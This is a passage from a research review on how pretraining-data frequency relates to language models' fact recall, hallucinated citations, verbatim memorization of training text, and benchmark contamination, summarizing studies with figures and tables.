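The correlation of 0.93 is between frequency and the probability of a correct answer across groups of facts. Individual facts are much harder to predict. Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule for each language, predicting that the model will recall a fact if its count is above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on the same facts they used to evaluate the rule. For English it was 108 documents, and the rule was right 82 percent of the time. Predicting success every time would have been right about 80 percent of the time, because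 the model recalled about that share of the English facts.

In the other 11 languages, the model recalled between 134 and 384 facts whose counts fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. However, many of the rare facts it recalled were in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a model can often guess correctly. Liu and colleagues write that establishing causes would require changing the corpus.

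### One entity under several names

If a model learned facts separately for each name that a person or organization goes by, its recall would depend on the count for the name used in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking 13 models the same questions under different names, taken from Wikipedia's redirects from alternative names to main articles. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

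Models handled changes in punctuation or accents well, but handled aliases and abbreviations less well. In a preliminary test on an existing set of questions, switching from the standard name to an alternative changed whether Pythia 12B answered correctly in 24 percent of pairs.

For the models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each entity was mentioned under any name and how often it was mentioned under the name used in the question. The two counts tend to rise together, so they calculated partial correlations, which measure how each count relates to accuracy after controlling for the other. For Pythia 12B, when questions used standard names, the partial correlation was 0.15 for the entity's total count and about zero for the name's count. When questions used alternative names, both counts correlated with accuracy, at 0.15 for the total and 0.06 for the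 name. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the name's count had the stronger correlation when questions used alternative names, at 0.11 compared with 0.07 for the total.

Models therefore seem to pool much of what they learn about an entity across its names, so the mentions that a search for one name misses can still matter. But these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 percent of the remaining variation in accuracy. The analysis also left out about 26,000 of the dataset's 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the entity linker never found the entity or never found it under that name.

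### Estimating frequency from the model itself

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effect of frequency inside the network. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as "capital of", the same linear formula converts any country's representation into approximately that of its capital. Researchers call this a linear representation of the relation.

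In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found that a relation consistently had a linear representation once its subjects and answers appeared together in the training data more than about one to two thousand times, depending on the model. This held regardless of when in training those occurrences came. Some relations had a linear representation at lower counts.

Merullo and colleagues then used a model with known counts to train a regression that predicts how often a term occurred in the training data from how well the linear formula worked. They applied it to a second model, trained on a different corpus, and used that corpus only to check the estimates. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. The error was low enough that they propose the method for models whose training data is not public.

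The method requires access to a model's internals, so it could work on a model like DeepSeek V4, whose weights are public, but outsiders couldn't use it on Claude. An estimate within a factor of ten could distinguish a famous fact from an obscure one, but it couldn't show whether a developer had removed half the documents on a topic.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Frequency might also affect how easily a prompt can override a fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told Pythia models that a country had a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. The models were more likely to give the memorized answer ("Warsaw" for Poland) for countries that appear more often in the Pile.

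Newer models don't all behave this way. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated the test on 31 models and found at least partial support for the pattern in 17. In Qwen3-32B, the largest, frequency had essentially no effect. This could be partly because the study took its frequencies from a general word-frequency list, which may not match Qwen3's training data well.

*MemoReason* (2026) used infini-gram counts from the training mix of Olmo 3 7B Think and also found no clear effect. The study replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse the model did on questions about the documents. If the model had been relying on memorized facts, documents with more common names should have shown larger drops. The correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. The average frequency of the names in a document is a crude measure of how well a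 model knows the facts in it, so this result doesn't rule out an effect. It does suggest that frequency predicts what a model can recall better than it predicts how much the model relies on memory when the answer is in the prompt.

### A formula for size and frequency

Larger models recall more of the rare facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) trained eight small models on the same roughly 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact. On facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, a Llama-type model with 360 million parameters scored 32.7 percent and one with 208 million scored 29.1 percent. On more frequent facts, the smaller model scored slightly higher, at 88.7 percent against 85.4.

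Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "education" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", and collected 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the title, authors, year and other details of each one against scholarly databases. A language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The two scores multiplied together gave a quality score between 0 and 1. (Smith co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors checked it against human judgements, which agreed 94 percent of the time, and it never accepted a fabricated reference.)

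For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they fitted:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Quality is close to 0 for small models on rare topics, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off near 1.

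The coefficients can be used to calculate how much larger a model must be to make up for a topic being rarer. If a topic is ten times rarer, log₁₀ S falls by 1 and the sum in brackets falls by 0.46. To make up for that, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46/1.48, or about 0.31. Since 10^0.31 is about 2.05, the model has to be about twice as large. A topic a hundred times rarer requires a model about 4.2 times as large. Smith and colleagues also fitted the formula to a simpler score, whether the title matches a real paper. With those coefficients, a topic ten times rarer requires a model about 1.8 times as large.

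The exchange rate seems to favour large models, but it depends on how the study measured frequency. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data of any of the 38 models. They used the same figures for every model, counting the works in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, that mention the topic in their title or abstract. S therefore measures how much scholars have written about a topic, and its relation to any training corpus is an assumption. If mentions in the corpus grow only with the square root of S, a topic ten times rarer in the corpus is a hundred times rarer in OpenAlex, and a model would need to be about four times as large to offset that, rather than twice as large.

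S also affects how hard the task is. OpenAlex lists 5.9 million works on education and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. A model asked for any ten references on education has far more correct answers to choose from, and a plausible invented title is more likely to match a real one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't separate the number of facts about a topic from how often each one is repeated.

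Another of their results partly avoids this problem. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models can recall less famous papers, as the theory predicts, although highly cited papers are also older and appear in more contexts.

The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. The range of 74 to 94 percent that the abstract reports within individual model families is evidence about size only, although the abstract presents it as a rise in the same figure. It comes from fitting a straight line to size and average quality, with no information about topics, which gives 94 percent for the six Llama models and 74 percent for the three Mistral models. Averaging over topics removes most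 of the variation that frequency would have to explain, and a line through three points usually fits well.

The fit couldn't include models whose size is secret, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A broader comparison did include them, and 37 of its 38 models did better on topics with more published works. The median rank correlation was 0.55.

Extrapolating the formula is risky. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The coefficients as printed give about 33 trillion, so rounding alone changes the estimate by a third. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take over 10¹⁸ parameters, about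 20,000 times Smith and colleagues' estimate. The tasks and models differ, but such a wide gap suggests that neither number is very useful for planning.

### Are frequent facts easier for other reasons?

Famous facts differ from obscure ones in more than frequency. They tend to be simpler, and their answers are often common words. Many are old and haven't changed, so documents from different years agree. People express them in many ways, and related facts make them easier to guess. Any of these differences could make recall correlate with frequency, even if repetition itself had little effect.

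Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions with few relevant documents, where models answering from memory did worst. Models given the right paragraph showed the same trend as the people. This is good evidence that the rare questions are not harder to understand, but a fact that is easy to find on a page could still be hard to memorize.

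Varied wording is a more serious confounder. Researchers can control for it by inventing facts, since an invented person has no fame. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments of this kind, in which models trained on made-up biographies could later answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it phrased in several ways. It concludes from them that repeating a fact in a single form isn't enough.

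*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. The model got 2.9 percent of the questions right when training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 36.8 percent when it had used varied examples. Some of the questions required the model to apply or combine facts, which probably favours varied training, and fine-tuning on a few facts is not the same as pretraining. Even so, a thousand copies of one sentence may have a very different effect from a thousand differently worded sentences stating the same fact, though the count is the same.

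Researchers can also estimate causal effects from existing data, which takes less compute than retraining models. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* and concluded that how often two terms appear together influences a model's answers. Confounders that researchers haven't thought to measure can bias such estimates.

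Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, intervened on real pretraining text at a lower cost than Kandpal and colleagues. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose facts that a model recalls at a particular checkpoint, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Search the text the model trained on just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both France and Paris.
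3. Edit those documents so that the two names no longer appear together, return to the previous checkpoint, and repeat that part of the training.

If the model from the repeated run is worse at recalling the chosen facts, the edited documents must have contributed to that recall. Nadkarni and colleagues report that their results support the link between co-occurrence and recall, but that the documents they identified don't fully account for what the models recall. This is partly expected because the earlier checkpoint had already trained on other documents about France. Documents that never mention both names could also have helped.

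Together, the interventions show that documents connecting two entities help a model learn the fact that links them. But none of these studies varied the number of real documents step by step while keeping their wording equally diverse, so we can't tell how much of the correlation's slope comes from repetition rather than from the other advantages of famous facts.

### Predicting false statements

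Models often answer confidently when they don't know a fact, so low frequency should predict errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) supports this mathematically, showing that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Birthdays are a clear case because a model can't infer them from a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. With an open corpus, researchers could directly measure the share of birthdays that appear once.

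Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on how often wrong answers appear in the corpus. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a model can produce a more common association even when the prompt points to the correct one. If Sydney appears with Australia more often than Canberra does, a model may name Sydney as the capital even though Canberra isn't rare. Predicting that mistake requires counting how often each city appears with Australia.

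Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models Smith and colleagues tested, gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B, another of the smallest models, gave at least one reference with a first author called Smith on each of the 24 topics. Larger models made errors that are harder for a reader to notice, such as citing a real paper with the wrong year or journal.

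Counts are much less useful for catching individual false answers. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looked up phrases from questions and answers in RedPajama and used their counts to predict which answers were false. The counts were weak predictors alone, but helped a little when combined with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. This is consistent with the OLMo and Pythia results, where frequency separated groups of facts well but individual facts poorly. A developer could reasonably use counts to decide which topics need more testing or a warning, but not to label single answers as true or false.

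These findings apply to answers from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, most of all for rare ones. The search program was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact, so frequency still had a small effect.

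## Searching the training text for what a model writes

Recalling a fact, such as that Dante was born in Florence, is usually harmless because nobody owns facts. But reproducing a chapter of a novel can infringe copyright, and reproducing a stranger's phone number can expose private information. Researchers can use an indexed corpus to check everything a model writes for passages that also occur word for word in its training text.

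### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text. It is verbatim if every token matches, and near-verbatim if a few tokens differ. How many may differ varies by study. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, allow up to five changed, missing or extra tokens in a 50-token passage.

Extraction means getting a passage of training text out of a model by prompting it. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, a broader term that in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also covers text that researchers can recover by examining the model in other ways.

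Many studies use the definition of extractable text from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given k tokens that immediately precede it in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

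Looser tests find far more. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, screened 10 million sentences from Dolma for passages that OLMo 7B might have memorized. The screening gave the model the correct preceding text before each prediction, and it turned up 6,831 candidates. When the model had to write 20 tokens by itself, it came close to the original for only 634 of them. (The second test also required a closer match, which accounts for some of the drop.)

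A capable model can also complete a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by prompting OLMo 2 32B with 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia entries dated before its training cutoff and 5,000 dated after it. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the older entries and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. When it had to complete 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74 percent of the older entries and one of the newer ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore much better evidence of memorization than a 10-token match.

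Greedy decoding is also simpler than what chatbots usually do, which is to pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce each 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They compared these probabilities with those for a newer book by the same author. Passages making up 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than any newly written passage in the later book, which is evidence that the model had memorized them.

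Many of those passages would almost never appear in practice. A passage with the lowest probability that counted as memorized, about 10⁻²¹, would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would produce only about 12 percent of the book verbatim. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it is more probable than comparable unseen text and nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

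### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues made the first broad measurements of memorization in 2022, using four models trained on the Pile, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages completed correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of the passage's number of occurrences in the corpus, the model's size, and the prompt's length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. For the largest model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33 to 65 percent.

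These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately oversampled repeated text. From a random sample, they estimated that at least 1 percent of the Pile was extractable from the largest model.

To check for memorization, GPT-2 was given the same prompts as a model of similar size trained on the Pile. GPT-2, which was trained on different web text, completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while the Pile model completed 40 percent.

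The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter model did. Careful curation might have prevented memorization, or small differences between the corpora might have changed what the model memorized. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because they didn't have OPT's exact training data.

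In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer could predict, using little compute, which passages a large model would memorize. They prompted Pythia models with 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. Of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model memorized, 96 percent were also memorized by the 12-billion-parameter model, but these made up only 20 percent of what the larger model memorized. A checkpoint of the 12B model from about 16 percent of the way through training had memorized only half of the passages that the finished model would. A developer who finds that a small or partly trained model has not memorized a sensitive document therefore has little assurance that the finished large model won't.

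More recently, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026) found earlier warning signs of memorization. They looked at how well Pythia 1B predicted each passage and how training updates affected that prediction. At step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, they could predict with 91 percent accuracy which passages the finished model would memorize. However, they used only 128 passages, half of them memorized. If 1 percent of passages in a real corpus were memorized and the method were 91 percent accurate on memorized and unmemorized passages alike, false alarms would outnumber correct warnings by about ten to one.

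The analysis also suggests why repetition matters. Training on other text tends to undo the memorization of passages that occur more than five times in the corpus, so the model needs further training on them to retain them. Other training mostly leaves rarer memorized passages intact.

Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the passages that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorized. In those passages, only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. An exact-match test can therefore give different results for the same model and passage.

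### Comparing model families

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran the 32-token test on 20 models from six open-data families: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder. Within each family, the memorization rate rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, trained only on code, memorized nearly 10 percent of the sampled passages, while the first OLMo models had the lowest rates.

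More capable models did not always memorize at a higher rate. Olmo 3 memorized at a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Olmo 3's larger corpus. But they tested each family on its own training text, so a gap between two families could come from the models, the text, or how often the text repeats. They also did not test unseen passages for comparison, which matters because code is often predictable enough for a model to complete without having memorized it.

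Code, mathematics and other highly structured text made up about three quarters of what the Pythia models memorized. Larger models within a family generally had a higher share of ordinary prose in their memorized text, rising from 22 percent for OpenLLaMA 3B to 28 percent for the 13B version. This matters for copyright because novels and news articles are prose.

Chen and colleagues left out Apertus because a corpus rebuilt from its developers' scripts might not match the original.

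### How much of a model's writing is new

These tests all start with a known passage, but *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) starts with what the model wrote. It defines n-gram novelty as the share of a text's n-token sequences that do not occur in the training corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of the words "hello" and "world", each letter is a token, and the model writes "lloyd". The two-letter sequences "ll" and "lo" occur in "hello", but "oy" and "yd" are new, so novelty is 50 percent. Of the three three-letter sequences, only "llo" occurs in the corpus, so novelty is 67 percent.

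Merrill and colleagues generated 500 texts with Pythia 12B, without a prompt, and searched for their n-grams in the Pile. They compared the results with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. Of the model's two-token sequences, 8 percent did not appear in the Pile, compared with 5 percent for the human writers. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93 and 98 percent, so the model repeated longer stretches more often than people did. Genre could explain part of the difference, since much of what Pythia copied was licences and standard code, which are rare in Reddit posts.

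When Merrill and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly, the share of generated ten-token sequences that were novel fell from 93 to 71 percent. Larger models also produced less novel text than smaller ones. A copying rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

### PropMe

Prompting a model with the start of a training document shows what it can reproduce, but most users don't have the document. Barmina and colleagues designed PropMe to compare this capability with a model's propensity to copy, meaning how much it reproduces when nobody is trying to extract anything. They used five kinds of prompt:

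1. No prompt, only the marker that signals the start of a document.
2. One common word, such as "The".
3. An everyday sentence, written by volunteers for a public collection.
4. A sentence that resembles the training text but comes from a source the model did not train on.
5. The first 50 tokens of a training document, known as a prefix prompt.

They removed every sentence of the third and fourth kinds that occurred in the model's training corpus. Overlap was common, with 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences appearing in Dolma 3.

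The study tested three base models: Comma 7B, Olmo 3 32B and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens. Two thirds of those tokens came from the Danish corpus Dynaword and one third from the Common Pile, so Barmina and colleagues checked DFM Decoder against both. For each kind of prompt and each of the four pairings of model and corpus, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. They then used SimpleTrace, their batch version of OLMoTrace, to search the full index for each output.

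The table gives the percentage of outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the corpus, leaving out matches that only repeat the same words in a loop.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Prefix prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
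| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

Prompts that were complete sentences led to far less copying than prefix prompts. With no prompt, the models copied about as much as with prefix prompts or more in three of the four pairings. The exception was DFM Decoder on the Common Pile, because without a prompt it mostly writes Danish and the Common Pile is in English.

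The propensity ratio compares the amount of copying with an ordinary prompt, p, to the amount with a prefix prompt, c. It is p / (p + c), so it is 0.5 when the two are equal and lower when the prefix prompt produces more copying. Barmina and colleagues mainly apply it to near-verbatim recall, the average share of an output's words that fall in closely matching blocks of a retrieved document. For Comma, recall was 0.0291 with prefix prompts and 0.0023 with everyday sentences, which gives a ratio of about 0.07. With no prompt, recall was 0.0353 and the ratio was 0.55.

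The ratio doesn't show how much a model copies. A model that copies in 1 percent of outputs under both conditions scores 0.5, and so does one that copies in 40 percent. Short matches can also make the ratio misleading. Measured by the share of outputs that occur in full in the corpus, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 with everyday English sentences. Most of the matching outputs were phrases like "Thank you!", and when the team counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, the score fell to zero.

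When the models copied text after a prefix prompt, they usually copied from documents other than the one in the prompt. Only 1 to 2 percent of outputs contained the document's next 50 tokens, although 9 to 14 percent contained a long match from somewhere in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues found a proportionally smaller gap in 2022. For passages that occurred 100 times, 16 percent of outputs matched the expected continuation and 33 percent occurred somewhere in the corpus. Studies that check only the expected continuation can therefore miss much of the copying.

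Comma still reproduced repeated passages far more often. It gave the true continuation in 0.9 percent of outputs when the passage occurred once in the corpus and in 48.5 percent when it occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 prompts. Further training removed little of the memorized text. DFM Decoder copied long passages of the Common Pile in 11.4 percent of outputs with prefix prompts, compared with 13.6 percent for Comma, but a third of its additional training was on the same corpus.

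### Judging privacy and copyright risk

Most of the long matches that the models produced without a prompt were boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matched outputs for each combination of model, corpus and kind of prompt, choosing mainly the longest matches. Comma mostly reproduced software licences, code and template pages. For Olmo 3, 72 of the 100 were code, often programming exercises. DFM Decoder's matches with Dynaword were formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. This is probably because a model without a prompt starts at the beginning of a document, where licences and standard headers tend to be.

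Olmo 3's rate of 41.4 percent is therefore less alarming than it seems. People are meant to copy licence notices, and a standard block of code contains no personal information. When Barmina and colleagues excluded outputs that looked like code, Olmo 3's rate without a prompt fell to 8.7 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for prefix prompts.

Some of the matches were not boilerplate. In 6.6 percent of Comma's outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent of those with prefix prompts, the longest match began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the corpus. Text that occurs once is more likely than repeated text to be a private message or an obscure author's work, though the study did not count how much of it was sensitive.

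An average rate is also weak evidence about any particular document. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but Cooper and colleagues found essentially no memorization when they ran the same test on *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report that two audits of their small model found negligible memorization, and they infer a low copyright risk under the conditions tested. The audits are reasonable evidence about the model overall, but an author would need a test of their own book. Barmina and colleagues likewise warn that a low propensity score doesn't show that a given document is safe.

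Verbatim search is a particularly incomplete test of privacy. If a model was trained on someone's medical history and described their illness in new words, the search would find nothing, although the harm could be the same. Near-verbatim matching can catch small changes in wording, but not a full paraphrase or a translation.

As with OLMoTrace, a match doesn't show which document, if any, caused the output. Researchers can test for causation by inserting chosen passages into the corpus before training.

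It is still unclear how often people encounter copied text. PropMe's sentences are not a sample of real requests. Its models are also base models, while most people use post-trained assistants, and post-training could make copying more or less common. Barmina and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Aerni and colleagues that gave chat models ordinary requests and found that up to 15 percent of their output overlapped with web text. That study counted matches of 50 characters, or about nine words, which is short enough to include many common phrases. It also had to search a snapshot of the web because the models' training data was not public.

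PropMe also did not test requests that give a work's title or author without quoting the text, which is how someone would normally ask a chatbot for a passage from a book.

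## Searching the training text for test questions

Researchers call training data contaminated when it contains test questions or their equivalents. A model trained on that data may score well because it has memorized the answers, even if it couldn't work them out. Developers can remove the questions they know about, but *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) pointed out that they can't know every test someone will later use. It argued for letting researchers query the training text themselves, which anyone can do with an open corpus.

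### Counting matching strings

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used their compressed index to search web text for questions from 24 widely used tests. Their method cuts each question into strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word, and calculates the share of those strings that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (strings that occur at least once) / (all strings in the question)

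A question of about 48 words has about 40 such strings. If the corpus contains 34 of them, η is 34/40, or 85 percent. Xu and colleagues call a question "dirty" if η is at least 80 percent, "clean" if it is below 20 percent, and "suspicious" if it is in between.

The 80 percent threshold is stricter than it sounds because the strings overlap. A word in the middle of a question falls in about nine strings, so changing that one word leaves only 31 of the 40 intact, or 78 percent. The question then counts as suspicious even though the rest is an exact copy. Short questions, by contrast, can match by coincidence. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense called CSQA, matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

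An early version of the paper covers 46 TB of text, and its highest rate of dirty questions is 40.1 percent, for the reading test SQuAD. The version that Xu and colleagues published in November 2025 covers 83 TB, and its highest rate is 74.2 percent, for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The table below uses the later figures and gives the percentage of dirty questions in the Pile, in the web corpus DCLM-baseline, and in six monthly releases of Common Crawl from the first half of 2025. For large tests, the team checked a sample of 1,000 questions.

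| Test | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Six crawls, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 to 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 to 11.9 |
| OpenBookQA | school science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 to 30.2 |
| SQuAD | reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 to 33.0 |
| CoQA | reading comprehension | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
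| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.7 to 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 to 40.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| MBPP | short Python tasks | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The GSM8K figure for DCLM-baseline is doubtful. The paper's table of rates gives 5.0 percent, but its table of counts lists 4 dirty questions out of 1,000, which would be 0.4 percent. The zeros for AIME 2024 in the two older corpora are expected because both predate the competition. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a rate of 40 percent is 12 questions.

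For several of the older tests, DCLM-baseline has a higher contamination rate than any of the 2025 crawls. Xu and colleagues think this is because DCLM-baseline is larger and consists of high-quality text selected from a decade of crawls. Selecting for quality may itself increase contamination, if a filter that favours clear, educational writing also favours exam questions.

The rate for GSM8K was 0.7 percent in the April crawl, 74.2 percent in May and 7.3 percent in June. Xu and colleagues trace most of the GSM8K matches to a dataset on the Hugging Face website that reuses the problems with deliberately wrong solutions, to test whether models can find the errors. Most of the jump could have come from the crawler happening to collect one such dataset. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) had also found that contaminated questions were concentrated on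 certain web domains, and suggested that developers could block those domains.

The rates for SQuAD and CoQA measure overlap with the passages rather than the questions, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages in tests of reading comprehension. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a rate of 40.1 percent shows that the corpus contains many of them, as one would expect of any large web corpus. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports the same pattern in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, where much of the overlap was in the texts.

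### How often the answer appears beside the question

A test question in the training text is less useful for cheating if its answer is missing. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the dirty questions in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the January 2025 crawl. For each question, they gave it about 850 characters of the corpus around the rarest matching string.

| What the excerpt contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
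|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question only | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The correct answer therefore appeared near the question in 64 to 85 percent of cases. Reading tests raise these shares because their passages normally contain the answers, and they make up more than a quarter of the matches in DCLM-baseline. However, GPT-4o-mini was given only one excerpt per question, so it would have missed an answer key at the bottom of the page. The team did not classify the May crawl. If the dataset of wrong solutions accounts for the 74.2 percent, most of those matches may lack the right answer.

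Some of the questions were on the web before anyone used them to test a model. AIME problems, for example, appear on a site that publishes past competitions. Others appeared on the web afterwards, because blog posts and papers quote them as examples. The Pile contains an answer from OpenBookQA (a hawk is most likely to swoop down on a gecko) because it includes a research paper about OpenBookQA.

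### Does contamination raise scores?

Finding a question in the corpus doesn't show that it raised a model's score. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI measured the effect for GPT-3 by removing every question that overlapped with the training text and scoring the model again on the rest. In a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged as potentially contaminated, but in most cases the score barely changed. OpenAI concluded that either its search flagged far too many questions or contamination had little effect.

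Developers who find overlap often report it as a share of the corpus, which makes it look tiny. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training corpus, reports a search of about 62 million documents for questions from nine tests. The search found 243 documents with overlap, about 4 per million, which the paper calls negligible. But those 243 documents contained material from 517 test questions, 322 of them from MMLU. A few documents are enough to contaminate a test if each is a page of exam questions.

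*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) went further than OpenAI by retraining. It proposed a new way of selecting training text and tested whether the method improved scores only by selecting more test questions. It indexed 303,139 questions from 12 tests and deleted every row of a corpus that shared 13 consecutive words with any of them, which removed 0.13 percent of 630 million rows. It then repeated the selection and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of the remaining text. The method still improved scores, and the study concludes that contamination can't explain the improvement, because a model can't have memorized questions that don't overlap with its training text.

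That is good evidence against copied questions as the explanation. It says little about questions that appear in the corpus in different words. (Other researchers have approached the problem from the opposite direction, by adding test sets to the pretraining data on purpose.)

### Test questions in other words

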